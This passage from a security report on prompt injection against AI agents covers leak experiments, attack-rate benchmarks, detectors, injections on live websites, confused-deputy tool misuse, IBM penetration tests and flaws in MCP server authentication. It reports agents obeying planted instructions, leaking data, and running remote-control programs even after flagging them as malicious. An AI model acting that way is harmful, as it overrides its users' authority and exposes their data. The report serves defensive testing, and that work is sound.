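Rahman and Kim then checked whether the routine wording was overcoming the confidentiality policy. They removed the policy from GPT-4o's instructions and ran both sets again. The hostile pages still never worked. The routine pages worked in 38.1% of trials without the policy (95% confidence interval 31.0 to 45.8%) and 31.9% with it (25.2 to 39.4%). The intervals overlap, and an identical set-up had produced 31.9% in one run and 40% in another, so a gap of six percentage points could easily be chance.

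If the policy had been restraining the model, removing the policy should have made a large difference. GPT-4o apparently ignored the hostile pages because of its training, and followed the routine ones because it treated their instructions as part of its task. Rahman and Kim therefore attribute the leaks to the model confusing instructions with data, not to an attack that overcame its refusals.

A more explicit policy helped. When Rahman and Kim listed several ways of leaking the secret and prohibited sending it "in any form", the leak rate fell to zero in 120 trials. With the list but without that phrase, the rate was 48.8%, so developers can hardly rely on a rule that is so sensitive to its wording.

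The experiment also suggests that someone who obtains a working page can adapt it easily, even without the skill to invent one. Rahman and Kim rewrote one successful page five times, and the new versions worked between 0 and 100% of the time, with a mean of 52%. An attacker who tried three of them would have had about a 96% chance of at least one success. Thirteen pages built around new pretexts failed in all 130 trials, but 25% of trials succeeded when Rahman and Kim inserted four pretexts of the same general kind into a page that had already worked.

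A list of well-known hostile phrases is therefore a poor penetration test, because the support assistant might reject all of them and still follow a ticket that reads like the company's own procedures.

### Attack rates for current models

Much of the public evidence on stronger models comes from competitions run by the security company Gray Swan with the UK AI Security Institute, its US counterpart and several model developers. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian et al., 2026) describes one in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts against 13 models working as agents that called tools, wrote code or operated a computer. Participants averaged nearly 600 attempts each, so they had many chances to learn from failures.

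The attacks succeeded 8,648 times, or in 3.2% of attempts. Every model failed sometimes, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some strategies worked across several model families and in 21 of the 41 scenarios, so an attacker doesn't have to start again for each product.

Those models date from 2025. Gray Swan has held further rounds since, including in June, July and August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) from the AI developer Reflection. Gray Swan also turns successful attacks into a benchmark, in which the attacker tries to cause an irreversible harmful action, such as sending out private data, deleting data or making a payment.

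In September 2026, Anthropic published results for Claude Fable 5.1 on this benchmark and on several harder tests. Except in the first row, the last two columns of the table show the share of attempts that succeeded, followed by the number of scenarios with at least one success.

| Task | Attempts | Where the attacks came from | Without injection detectors | With detectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
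| Coding, tool use and computer use, 37 scenarios | Up to 15 | A fixed set from public competitions | 0.1% chance of success after one attempt, 1.0% after 15 | Not tested |
| Coding, 40 scenarios | 200 per scenario | An automated attacker trained on the same scenarios | 9.26%; 31 of 40 | 2.05%; 18 of 40 |
| Coding, same 40 scenarios | 200 per scenario | A stronger version of that attacker | 56.87%; 38 of 40 | 12.80%; 36 of 40 |
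| Computer use, 14 scenarios | 200 per scenario | An automated attacker trained on the same scenarios | 0.07%; 2 of 14 | 0.07%; 2 of 14 |
| Web browsing, 110 scenarios | 10 per scenario | Professional testers, working against an older model | 2.64%; 10 of 110 | 0%; 0 of 110, with an added check on tool calls |

Both 0.07% and 57% are accurate per-attempt failure rates for Fable 5.1. The lower figure, in the first row, comes from 1,804 fixed attacks that had worked on several models in the competitions. On the same benchmark, Claude Opus 5 had a 4.8% chance of failing at least once in 15 attempts. The best model from another company, Gemini 3.7 Flash, had a 9.2% chance, and most others had between 24 and 53%. Anthropic left out models that participants had attacked directly, because attacks tailored to a model make it look worse than its rivals.

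Results from a fixed set also go out of date. In July 2026, Opus 5 failed only 2.0% of the time after 15 attempts, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. The September figure was more than twice as high. By then, Anthropic's results covered nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks, and included answers from the older models that its safety filters redirect some requests to. The rate could therefore rise without any change to Opus 5.

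The automated attacker in the coding tests is Gray Swan's Shade, which combines search, training and human insight to improve its attacks. Gray Swan trained Shade against earlier Claude models, then ran it unchanged against the new ones. Longer and more varied training alone raised its success rate against Fable 5.1 from 9% to 57% on the same scenarios. Anthropic calls the test highly permissive because a real attacker would rarely know the target so well or make 200 attempts unnoticed. However, the test was easier on the model in one respect, because Shade could not learn from its failures against Fable 5.1.

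Most of the responses behind the 57% came from an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, because a filter for cybersecurity topics diverted about 64% of requests to it. Every successful attack went through Opus 4.8, and none came from the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. This is encouraging for Fable 5.1, but the filter may have diverted the most effective attacks. It also makes no difference to the user which model obeyed the attacker. A filter meant to prevent misuse seems to have made the product more vulnerable to injection, and Anthropic is working on how its filters interact.

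A more capable model isn't necessarily more resistant. Against the stronger Shade, Opus 5 failed in 91% of attempts, while Claude Sonnet 5, from a less capable series, failed in 19%.

*GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that OpenAI's model was 99.99% robust to direct injection and 97.13% robust to indirect injection. A failure rate of almost 3% would be too high for an agent that processes hundreds of hostile messages. This figure is comparable with Anthropic's only if the tasks and the attacker were the same.

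Other benchmarks change the tasks. *FrontierBreach*, from the security company PromptArmor, uses long office assignments, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending a trading strategy. PromptArmor describes it as the only known benchmark with a successful attack on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. The company has a commercial interest in finding weaknesses, but a single reproducible success would show that a model can be vulnerable even if no attacks succeed on other benchmarks. Rahman and Kim argue that older academic benchmarks, including AgentDojo (2024), can overstate safety because they rely on fixed sets of attacks.

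### What training and detectors can do

OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that by July 2026 the company's newest models had reached the top of the commonly used robustness tests. OpenAI responded by training a model, GPT-Red, to attack its other models. GPT-Red learns through self-play, in which systems improve by competing with each other. OpenAI uses the weaknesses it finds to make models more robust before wider release. An automated attacker can produce far more varied attacks than human testers.

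A trained model may still learn to resist only the kinds of attack it has seen. Rahman and Kim tested this with a tool-calling agent built on a Llama model trained with SecAlign, a defence published in 2025. When they gave it the routine pages, the agent leaked the secret in 32.5% of trials, compared with 21.2% for the same model without the defence. The difference may be chance, but the training did not prevent the leaks.

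SecAlign did work on the attacks it was made for. When Rahman and Kim tried a standard hostile command, the undefended model followed it in all 20 trials and the SecAlign model in none. SecAlign's designers had trained it for text tasks, not for agents that guard a secret, so the test used it outside its intended purpose, as companies often do with models.

A detector has a simpler job than the agent because it only classifies text. In the same study, GPT-4o mini, used as a detector, flagged the eight poisoned pages from the second set in all 80 trials, with no false alarms on clean pages. As an agent, the same model had leaked the secret in 62.5% of trials on those pages. Rahman and Kim regard the perfect score as an upper limit because they had told the detector what behaviour to look for.

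All 48 of Rahman and Kim's attempts against ChatGPT failed, even though some of the same pages had worked every time on GPT-4o outside the product. ChatGPT might have used a detector, a different model or stricter instructions, but they could not tell from outside. With only 48 attempts, the true success rate could be as high as 7.4%.

Detectors vary widely in quality. In an earlier Anthropic test of browser agents, an adaptive attacker had 100 attempts per environment and succeeded in 8.0% of the attacks that Claude Opus 4.5 encountered. Anthropic's original safeguards lowered the success rate only to 7.6%, while an improved set lowered it to 1.4%.

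Even good detectors protect less well against an attacker who can keep trying. Anthropic's detectors inspect tool results before the model acts on them. Against the stronger Shade, they cut the share of successful attempts on Fable 5.1 from 57% to 13%, but Shade still succeeded at least once in 36 scenarios, down from 38. For Opus 5, the share fell from 91% to 18%, and Shade still succeeded at least once in all 40 scenarios. The detectors helped more against the weaker Shade, where they fully protected Fable 5.1 in 13 more scenarios.

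Attackers can also write text to get past a defence once they know how it works. In *The attacker moves second* (2025), cited by Anthropic, Nasr and colleagues used stronger adaptive attacks to bypass published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection.

One reply is that an imperfect defence can still be useful. At a success rate of 57%, an attacker needs about two attempts on average, and at 13% about eight. Each failure gives the company another chance to notice the attack, especially if the attacker can't see how the agent works. This argument is strong when an attacker has to submit ticket after ticket to one company, but weaker when the attacker sends the same email to a thousand companies, since each of them sees only one attempt. Even at a success rate of 0.1%, that attacker can expect about one success.

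Training and detectors are therefore worth having because they reduce the number of attacks that get through, but the company still needs a plan for those that do. In Anthropic's browser test, none of 1,100 attempts succeeded against the best-performing defence, which combined detectors with a separate classifier that can block a dangerous tool call. However, the testers had developed those attacks against an older model and had not tailored them to this combination. Other designs limit what a misled agent can do, and don't rely on any model to recognise the attack.

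### Injections on live websites

All these rates come from tests. Scans of the open web can find attempts at such attacks, but they rarely show whether any agent obeyed.

In March 2026, Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described twelve cases of instructions to AI systems on live web pages. Some look like jokes or protests, such as an instruction on a personal website for AI visitors to print the word "cabbage" five million times. Others try to make an agent buy running shoes, delete a database or send $5,000 to someone's payment account. One page, an advertisement for "military" glasses, contained 24 attempts to make an AI reviewer approve a scam. Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case of such an attack working on an ad-review system in actual use.

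Across all of Unit 42's detections, the most common aims were making the model produce irrelevant output (28.6%) and destroying data (14.2%). Unit 42 doesn't say how many pages these percentages are based on. It rates severity by what the author intended, because it has little information about which attempts work. A request to delete a database therefore counts as critical even if the agents that read the page can only write summaries.

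Most of the detected attempts were crude. About 85% used social engineering, such as a false claim of authority or a fake compliance test, and 38% of the injected text was plainly visible on the page.

Google also found similar material when it searched a repository of two to three billion crawled pages per month, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*. Forcepoint's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* describes ten verified cases, including attempts at financial fraud and the theft of API keys, which are passwords that programs use. Forcepoint found them by searching for stock phrases, such as commands to disregard earlier instructions.

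Searching a crawl of public web pages for stock phrases is likely to miss the more dangerous attacks. Those phrases are typical of the openly hostile wording that GPT-4o ignored in every trial, and an injection written in routine language might contain none of them. Targeted attacks are also possible in practice. Cross cites EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that could let an injection extract data without any action by the user. An attacker targeting one company would probably use its email, ticket form or shared documents, which the crawl doesn't cover.

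## How a misled agent takes unauthorised actions through its tools

A model that follows an instruction planted in a ticket can only propose a tool call. In the invented test of the support assistant, the database carried out all 24 requests for another customer's record, because no software checked whether the ticket justified them.

### From a proposed call to its effect

Suppose customer A submits a malicious ticket, and the model responds by calling the lookup tool with customer B's number. The application checks that the tool exists and that the number has the right length. B's number passes because B is a real customer. The application then queries the database with the assistant's credentials. The database confirms that this account may read customer records and returns B's. Both checks work as designed, but neither compares the request with the ticket that Dana has opened.

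The table lists what software needs to establish before it carries out a call, with an example that each check should stop.

| What software should establish | Call that should fail | Why it may succeed |
|---|---|---|
| The task needs this tool | Dana asks for a summary of a ticket, and the assistant sends an email | The application offers every tool during every task |
| The arguments fit the task | The assistant looks up customer B while working on A's ticket | The application checks only the format of the number |
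| The employee has the right to this action | A trainee who may not see customer records asks for one | The database sees only the assistant's account |
| The calls so far do not add up to a forbidden action | The assistant reads a customer's record, then emails an outside address | The application judges each call separately |

The direct test of the access layer described earlier covers the first three rows. For the last, testers need to send the lookup and the email in the same session, because software can catch the combination only if it keeps a record of earlier calls.

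We can write the first three checks using sets. Let U be the actions the employee may take, T the actions the current task needs, and S the actions the assistant's account can perform. The assistant should be able to perform only actions in all three sets, U ∩ T ∩ S, but a service that checks only the account allows everything in S. For the broken kettle, T might consist of reading A's record, searching the returns policy and emailing A at the registered address. Reading B's record is in S, and it is also in U because Dana's job allows her to open any customer's record. Only T excludes it, so giving the assistant Dana's rights instead of its own broad account would not stop this attack.

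T is the hardest of the three to write down. Companies already keep lists of what each employee and account may do, but few have a list of what each task requires. A support ticket is an easy case because the application has the customer's number before the model runs. But if Dana asks the assistant to clear the week's backlog, nobody can list the necessary actions in advance. A narrow rule also blocks some legitimate work. If one customer bought the kettle as a gift for another, the assistant may need both customers' records.

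The fourth check matters when each call is legitimate on its own. Microsoft (2026) describes a scenario in which a finance agent uses an outside company's tool to check suppliers' bank details. Someone changes the tool's description to include an instruction to fetch the last thirty unpaid invoices, summarise them and attach the summary to the agent's request. The agent's job includes both reading invoices and sending requests to that tool, but together the two calls give the outside company confidential data from thirty invoices.

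A strict argument check might catch this at the second call, because a tool that verifies one supplier's bank details doesn't need a summary of thirty invoices. It would be much harder to catch if the tool accepted free text. Emails have the same problem, since software can compare a customer number with a ticket but can't easily tell whether a paragraph contains someone else's data. For the support assistant, it would be simpler to restrict the recipient than to check the text. Once B's record is in the context, the application could allow emails only to B's registered address until the task ends and the context is cleared.

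### When the user really does have the right

An agent limited to its user's permissions can still leak data, as a case from July 2026 shows. *Invisible Ink* (2026), an article from the security vendor Secure.com, reports that researchers at Manifold Security demonstrated an attack in Azure DevOps, Microsoft's service for storing code and managing software projects. The attacker puts instructions that the browser doesn't display in the description of a pull request, which is a proposed change to a project's code. When a developer asks a coding agent to review the change, the agent reads the hidden text, fetches data from other projects and leaks it. *Azure DevOps Prompt Injection Targets AI Coding Agents* (Underhill, 2026) explains that the agent reaches the sensitive data with the developer's permissions.

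The attacker may have no access to those other projects, but the developer does, so the service has no reason to refuse the request. Agents can connect to Azure DevOps through an MCP server. *Azure DevOps Model Context Protocol (MCP) Server*, guidance from Defra, the UK's environment department, warns that this server runs with the user's full permissions and lists malicious instructions in a bug report as a risk. It also mentions a different confused deputy problem, in which a malicious script on the developer's machine sends commands to the server.

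Security teams often recommend letting an agent act with the user's rights instead of those of a powerful shared account. This is an improvement, because an attack on a junior developer's agent can then reach only what that developer can read. But companies tend to give code review to experienced staff, who often have access to many projects. An agent reviewing one pull request needs access to only one project, or perhaps two, and its permissions could be limited to those.

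One available control restricts the server by type of data, but it doesn't separate one project's repositories (collections of code and its history) from another's. Defra explains that administrators can limit the server to certain "domains", such as work items, repositories or wikis. That would keep an agent that only reviews code away from confidential wiki pages, but the agent would still need access to repositories.

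In April 2026, Microsoft (2026) announced labels that show whether a tool only reads data, can destroy data or interacts with outside systems. These labels help a model choose sensible actions, but a misled model can disregard them. They could also give a false sense of safety if a company let every read-only tool run without further checks. A tool that fetches a confidential file is correctly labelled read-only, yet fetching such a file was the unauthorised step in this attack.

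*Invisible Ink* reports that Microsoft's protection against this kind of attack left one route uncovered. Testers should therefore plant a harmless instruction in every field that an agent reads, including titles, descriptions, comments and attachments, because a filter that works on one field may not be applied to another. They should also check the service's logs. If an agent uses a developer's credentials, its requests may appear under the developer's name, and an investigator might suspect the developer of stealing the data.

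Manifold's proof of concept shows that the path existed, but not how often the attack would work against different agents.

### A bug report that led to other customers' code

The most detailed public account of such faults in commercial products is *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, May 2026), from IBM Research. It describes two tests that the team carried out on proprietary agents in 2025. Most earlier research had examined open-source agents, and one might expect the products of companies with formal security reviews to have fewer such faults.

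The first product was an assistant for developers who use GitHub, a website for storing and discussing code. People report bugs there by opening an "issue". If a repository's owner added a special tag to an issue, the assistant copied the repository to its own server. One or more agents read the report, looked for the faulty code and proposed a fix. A judge module chose among their answers by majority vote or with another model. If the owner had switched on editing, more agents wrote code changes, and a judge model selected one to post as a comment or a pull request.

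The testers considered one attacker who could only read the code and open issues, as almost anyone can on a public repository, and another who could also change the code. IBM's team had the product's source code, a diagram of its infrastructure and an isolated copy to attack. They believe a determined attacker could have learned much the same by experimenting from outside, but that having the source code made the analysis faster.

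Someone who could only open an issue could influence the fixes. The assistant compared the error messages in a bug report with the code, without trying to reproduce the bug, and if they disagreed, it often relied on the report. An attacker could therefore report an invented error and include instructions to alter the assistant's copy of the code until it matched. The original repository stayed unchanged, but the assistant based its recommendations on the falsified copy. Having several agents vote would probably have given little protection, because they would all have read the same report.

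The assistant also posted detailed comments when an attack failed. An attacker could practise against the assistant in a private repository, learn from those comments and then attack a more valuable target.

The same issue could do more serious damage through the assistant's terminal tool, which ran text commands on the server. The developers had restricted the tool to certain commands, but the testers found that some of these could start other programs. They used them to run their own code and open a connection from the server to a computer they controlled. The server had access to cloud storage with copies of other subscribed repositories, so an attacker who could only report a bug could reach other customers' code if a repository owner tagged the report.

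Several checks could have limited this chain. A stricter rule on arguments might have prevented the testers from running their own programs. Blocking unknown destinations would have stopped the outgoing connection, and storage permissions limited to one repository would have protected the others.

### A platform that ran its users' code

The second product let customers build chatbot agents from a library of tools and publish them at a public address. The testers acted as an ordinary customer and wanted to know whether someone could get from an agent into the platform that hosted it. They did not test whether a customer could build a malicious chatbot, which was clearly possible.

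Two of the tools ran code on the provider's servers. One was a Python interpreter. When the testers asked the model for a program that would give them remote control of the server, the model identified the code as potentially unsafe, then wrote and ran it anyway. The other tool let customers write their own functions for agents to call, and its debug interface let them run a function directly with any arguments. Because this bypassed the model, even a model that refused every dangerous request would not have prevented it.

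Customers' code ran in a container, which is meant to isolate software from the rest of the server. This container could connect to any outside address and had access to sensitive parts of the host. The testers found that it held security certificates and details of internal services. Some data also remained after a session ended, so one customer might have been able to read files left by another.

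The developers regarded the product as a playground and expected customers to add safeguards before using their agents in production. That division of responsibility is reasonable for a chatbot's bad answers but not for the hosting platform, because customers can't repair the provider's container or protect themselves from other customers.

### Why the existing safeguards failed

Eykholt and colleagues asked the developers which security measures they had put in place before the tests. The GitHub assistant's team relied partly on user approval and considered an owner who tagged an issue to be "consenting to any and all actions performed by the agent". But owners applied the tag before the assistant had proposed any action, so they could not have known what they were approving. They also saw the issue as a formatted web page, while the assistant read the underlying text, which could contain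 instructions the page did not display.

If the assistant proposed a change to the code, the owner could still reject it. This second approval partly protected the repository but did not protect the server, because the assistant had already run its commands there. An approval step can prevent only actions that come after it, and only if the person approving sees the action itself.

For the terminal tool, the team relied on lists of permitted and banned commands. They compiled the permitted list from commands that the assistant often used in benchmark tests, and removed only those they recognised as dangerous. They assumed the rest were harmless, but some had little-known features for starting other programs. The filter also looked for exact patterns, and a command that matched the permitted list skipped the check against the banned list, so an attacker could get a banned command through by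 attaching it to a permitted one.

A command line is especially hard to check because its arguments can amount to a small program. The assistant's separate tools for browsing files were a better model, because a function that opens one file takes a single argument, and software can verify that the file belongs to the right repository. But an assistant that fixes bugs eventually needs to run the code it has changed. No list of commands is sufficient then, and the company has to isolate the environment where the code runs.

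Finally, the team assumed that the company's cloud infrastructure was secure enough because it already hosted other applications and had monitoring for unusual behaviour. Those applications carried out a fixed set of functions, whereas the agent could run new code in response to a stranger's text. The monitoring was meant to detect intruders, and it raised no alarm when the agent followed the attacker's instructions because the actions came from a trusted internal service instead of an outside address.

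The products didn't always log the agents' intermediate steps either. Ordinary logs recorded what an agent did to the server, but staff would struggle to work out why without the text it had read and the call it had proposed. During a test, the company should compare the time of each successful attack with its own alerts. The monitoring needs repair if nobody noticed 50 malicious tool calls, even if every call failed.

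Eykholt and colleagues recommend, among other measures, basing access on the details of each request, including the tool, the user's identity, the repository's owner and the data's sensitivity. They consider role-based access insufficient for agents. For the support assistant, the details would have to include the ticket.

### OpenClaw and what two tests can establish

Eykholt and colleagues reviewed the February 2026 code of OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, to see whether agents had become more secure since 2025. People send OpenClaw requests through apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram, and it can run commands, use a browser and work with files on its owner's computer.

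OpenClaw had far more protection than the two products from 2025. Owners could choose who could contact it in group chats and which tools it could use. Many tools could run in isolated containers, and an automated scan checked add-ons for malicious code. The project had also announced formal verification (mathematical proof that software follows its specification) for several components, but it later withdrew the material, so outsiders can't tell what it proved.

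More controls also meant more ways to misconfigure them. An owner could write rules for the whole system, one agent, one session or one tool, and the order of priority among them was complicated. Someone might accidentally permit a tool they meant to block. An automated audit may miss this mistake because the rule is valid and only the owner can tell that it has the wrong effect.

The reviewers were more concerned that the main session ran outside a container by default, usually with all the owner's rights on the computer, including the right to change OpenClaw's own code and settings. In theory, a malicious web page or file could make the agent turn off its own security features. Eykholt and colleagues do not report carrying out this attack. They regard the weakness as unavoidable when an agent can act as its user.

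"Unavoidable" seems too strong, because an owner could run the agent under a separate account that can't modify the agent's program or rules, though the agent then couldn't do some useful jobs, such as updating the system. Testers can check for the same fault in a company's agent by trying to change its access rules through its own tools. The support assistant, for example, doesn't need to be able to edit the list of addresses it may email.

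Two tests by one team can't show how common these faults are. The paper doesn't name the products or give the number of attempts behind each finding. The GitHub assistant used openly available models from 2025, and a current model might be harder to mislead with a false bug report. The server faults depend less on the model, and one demonstration is enough to prove that an outgoing connection is possible or that files survive a session.

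The paper gives no results from a retest, so the two products may have improved since. OpenClaw is a different product from different developers, so it can't show whether they have. Eykholt and colleagues chose it on the grounds that companies often copy or adapt influential open-source agents. It is a useful example of current design but weak evidence about progress in proprietary software.

### Requests from another agent

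Some companies divide work among several agents. The kitchen appliance company might have one agent that reads tickets and a second that can open records and send email. The first agent has no dangerous tools, but if it can ask the second for help, an attacker who misleads it with a malicious ticket may be able to use the second agent's tools indirectly.

In *The Dark Side of LLMs*, Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025) tested whether models are less careful with requests from other agents. They built three simple applications around an agent with a terminal tool. In the first, the malicious instructions came directly from the user. In the second, they were hidden in a document that the agent retrieved while answering an honest question. In the third, one agent retrieved the document and called a second agent, which had the terminal. An attack counted as successful if the agent installed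 and ran a program that gave the attacker remote control of the computer.

The study tested 18 models from 2024 and 2025: OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, 2.5 Flash and 2.5 Pro, and nine models from the Mistral, Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families. Each model received six malicious prompts on each route, made by combining two messages with three command sequences. A model counted as vulnerable if at least one of the six worked.

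| Source of the malicious request | Vulnerable models | Models that resisted all six prompts |
|---|---|---|
| The user | 17 of 18 (94.4%) | Llama 4 |
| A retrieved document | 15 of 18 (83.3%) | Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 4 |
| Another agent | 18 of 18 (100%) | None |

These percentages count the models that failed at least once, so they can be much higher than the success rate of a single prompt. If every prompt had an independent 40% chance of working, about 95% of models would fail at least once in six attempts. The figures do show that an attacker with a handful of prompts to try could get nearly all of these models to run the attacker's program.

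Lupinacci and colleagues conclude that models treat other agents as inherently trustworthy. The counts alone give only modest support for this. Three models resisted instructions in the document but followed them when they came from another agent, and no model did the reverse. If the route made no difference, there would be a one in eight chance of all three differences going in that direction. The results for a single prompt are somewhat stronger evidence. The prompt that did best between agents worked on all 18 models there and in 85.2% of attempts across the three routes, which implies that it worked in 28 of 36 attempts (78%) when it came from a user or a document. This comparison is slightly biased towards the conclusion because it uses the prompt that did best between agents.

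The study aimed to vary only the source of the request, but the second agent's instructions also told it that other agents would call it to complete operations. It may have complied because this was its assigned job, rather than because models generally trust other agents. The first agent may also have passed on the command without the surrounding text that made it look suspicious. The danger to a company is similar in each case, since many real systems give agents this kind of instruction.

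The set-up probably made all the models look weaker than they would in a carefully designed product. Lupinacci and colleagues used short instructions that asked the agents to work "efficiently and securely", to test the models' own caution. The malicious messages were blunt, with urgent demands and orders to ignore prior knowledge. GPT-4o ignored openly hostile pages in all of Rahman and Kim's trials, but it was vulnerable to every attack route that Lupinacci and colleagues tested. The two studies used different tasks, tools and ways of counting success, so neither gives a general failure rate for the model.

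Five models recognised the user's request as malicious and still carried it out. Lupinacci and colleagues attribute this to an assumption that "capability implies permission", meaning the models treated access to a tool as permission to use it. The same behaviour occurred with the Python interpreter in IBM's second test. A warning in a model's reasoning is useful to staff who monitor that reasoning, but the tool call goes ahead unless separate software stops it.

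The user may not notice anything either. In the document and multi-agent tests, every model that ran the malicious program also answered the user's question correctly.

In a system with several agents, a common mistake is to check only which agent is calling. The second agent, which can access records, might correctly identify the reading agent as belonging to the same company, but that doesn't show whether a ticket has misled the reading agent. The application should attach Dana's identity and the ticket number to the original request, outside the text that the models can change, and pass them along with every later call. The database can then refuse to return customer B's record, however many agents have forwarded the request. Testers can check this by having the reading agent request a record that the ticket doesn't justify. If the second agent obtains it, the reading agent can still use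 the second agent's access rights, even though the company gave them separate tools.

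## Weak points in connectors and tool servers

The support assistant can also use tools that other companies run. For example, the appliance company might connect it to a courier's MCP server to track parcels. The assistant would then depend on software that the appliance company didn't write and may not be able to inspect, and the courier would receive requests from an agent it knows little about.

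### How an agent connects to an MCP server

A Model Context Protocol (MCP) server can run on the user's computer or as a service on the internet. A local server runs under the user's account and takes its credentials from that computer. A remote server needs another way to identify the caller. The protocol's *Authorization* (2026), part of the specification released on 28 July 2026, bases remote authorization on OAuth, a common standard for giving a program limited access to an account without sharing the password.

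After someone has entered the server's address or picked the connector from a directory, the process runs roughly as follows:

1. The assistant's software, called the client, sends a request without credentials. The server refuses it and points to a document that names its authorisation server, which handles logins.
2. The client obtains an identifier from the authorisation server, unless it already has one.
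3. The client opens a browser window in which Dana logs in and approves the connection. The request names the MCP server and the permissions the client wants, which are called scopes.
4. The authorisation server sends a one-time code to the client's callback address, and the client exchanges the code for an access token.
5. The client attaches the token to every request. The MCP server checks the token, supplies a list of tools with descriptions, and carries out the model's calls.

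A safeguard called PKCE stops someone who steals only the code from exchanging it in step 4. The client generates a secret, sends only a value derived from it in step 3, and reveals the secret itself when it exchanges the code.

The Agentic AI Foundation, which governs MCP, makes the authorisation server responsible for establishing who the user is and what access they granted. It makes the MCP server responsible for checking whether the token is valid for that server and whether the server's own policy allows the call.

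| What one side takes on trust | What supports that trust | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The server's identity | Its web address and certificate | The right company may run the server badly or share the data |
| The tool descriptions | The publisher's honesty | A description can steer the model towards other tools |
| The access token | The server's checks on who issued it and for which service | The server may skip a check or confuse two users |
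| The token's scope | The user's approval | The scope may allow far more than the task needs |
| Later updates | An approval given before the update | New tools may do things nobody reviewed |

A correctly identified connector can still pass data to another company. PromptArmor's *2 in 5 Claude Connectors Call External AI* reviewed all 487 connectors in Claude's directory and found that 189 appear to call a second AI service. A business that uses a courier's connector might therefore send customers' addresses to a company it has not reviewed, even if it has reviewed both Anthropic and the courier.

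### Missing or weak authentication

The specification makes authorisation optional, even for remote servers. This is partly because the protocol's designers had simple desktop use in mind and added authentication later, as Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The risks in the protocol connecting AI to the digital world* (2025) explains. The first version, from November 2024, required no authentication for remote servers. OAuth followed in March 2025, and a rule that servers must check which service a token is for in June.

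In *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined how far real servers had caught up by May 2026. They searched FOFA and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected machines, and found 28,715 addresses of possible MCP servers. They sent MCP's opening message to each, and 7,973 replied as a working MCP server would. A manual check of 100 of these found one false match.

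Of the 7,973 servers, 3,233 (40.55%) offered their tools without authentication. Another 2,428 used OAuth, and 2,312 used a fixed token or API key. When Zhou and colleagues examined a random sample of the open servers, most were tests or demonstrations with no apparent sensitive data. One was a company's internal customer database, which let anyone query more than 5,000 records with names, phone numbers and addresses. The share of servers without authentication is therefore a poor measure of how much valuable data is exposed.

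They also tested the login process on 119 of the OAuth servers and found at least one flaw in every one. This result needs more caution than the first because the selection favoured servers with open registration and left out many of the better protected ones. The tests required servers that let any client register itself automatically, so the researchers started with the 1,118 that advertised this feature. They then removed duplicates and servers they couldn't test, including 316 with strict corporate access controls.

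The most common flaw was in that same feature, which let an anonymous client register any callback address on 114 of the 119 servers. An attacker could register their own address and send Dana a genuine login link that contains it. If she approves the request, the code goes to the attacker, who can exchange it for a token and use the server as Dana. PKCE was also missing or easy to weaken on 81 servers, and 72 didn't show users where the code would go. Zhou and colleagues report 325 flaws in total, although their counts for the nine types add up to 335.

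Ordinary websites have similar problems. Zhou and colleagues cite an earlier study in which 97 of 100 OAuth providers lacked a defence against at least one known threat. MCP seems to have adopted OAuth, a difficult standard, and made one of its riskier options convenient.

A tester first connects to the server without a token, requests the list of tools and calls a harmless one, then tries again with an expired token, an empty one and an easily guessed one. If the server uses OAuth, the tester also tries to register a client with a callback address that isn't permitted, tries to log in without PKCE, and checks whether the approval page shows the real destination.

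The fixes are mostly settings on the authorisation server, which should restrict callback addresses, require PKCE and display the destination. The July 2026 specification also deprecates open registration in favour of identifying each client by a web address that hosts its description. An attacker can still publish a description at their own address, but shouldn't be able to add a callback to a description hosted by a trusted company.

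### What happens when testers call the tools

A login check does not reveal faults in the tools behind it. In *Exposed by Design*, Padilla (2026) tested for such faults by sending requests to live servers. Padilla gathered addresses from eleven sources, including code repositories and MCP directories, in four runs during July 2026, then confirmed 640 servers and ran the full set of tests on 414 of them. Padilla designed tests for ten categories of vulnerability but ran only nine, because trying to overload a server could have disrupted real services.

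Padilla confirmed 68 vulnerabilities by hand and reported them to the software's maintainers. One document search tool passed its input straight into a database query, so a caller could change what the query returned. Another tool fetched any web address it received, apparently including an internal one from which cloud servers obtain credentials. The evidence was a delay of 11.9 seconds, compared with 0.3 seconds for a baseline request. Padilla did not retrieve any credentials, and the delay could have had other causes. A tester with the owner's permission can check the server's network log to see whether it contacted the internal address.

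The automated tests raised many more alerts, flagging 38 servers for passing input to a command line or database unsafely, 29 for requests to internal addresses and 47 for suspicious tool descriptions. Outside authentication, the counts for all categories total 275. Comparing this total with the 68 confirmed vulnerabilities doesn't give a false alarm rate, because one flawed package may run on several servers and Padilla manually reviewed only the stronger alerts.

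In Padilla's study, 91.8% of the tested servers lacked OAuth. Padilla calls these servers unauthenticated, but some used API keys or fixed tokens. The search also excluded servers that required a login in response to the opening message, which raised the percentage. A better measure of open access is the share of servers that let callers use tools without credentials, which was 23% (106 of 464) in the third run. This is lower than the 41% that Zhou and colleagues found, but the two studies used different samples and tests, so the difference doesn't show an improvement.

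Padilla also counted 687 tools that appeared to let callers run commands on the server without authentication. The count is based largely on the tools' names and descriptions, and one server can have several such tools. Some may run in an isolated container with nothing worth stealing. These tools are still an obvious place to start a penetration test, because an attacker who can call one directly doesn't have to trick a model into calling it.

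Scans of public servers don't accurately represent MCP as a whole. They miss local servers and those on private networks, and they count an abandoned demonstration the same as a service with a million users. Many public servers are also short-lived. Of the 464 servers in Padilla's third run, 193 had disappeared three days later. A company's internal servers could be more or less secure than the public ones. A professional security team may be responsible for them, or their developers may have skipped authentication because they trusted the private network, as probably happened with the exposed customer database.

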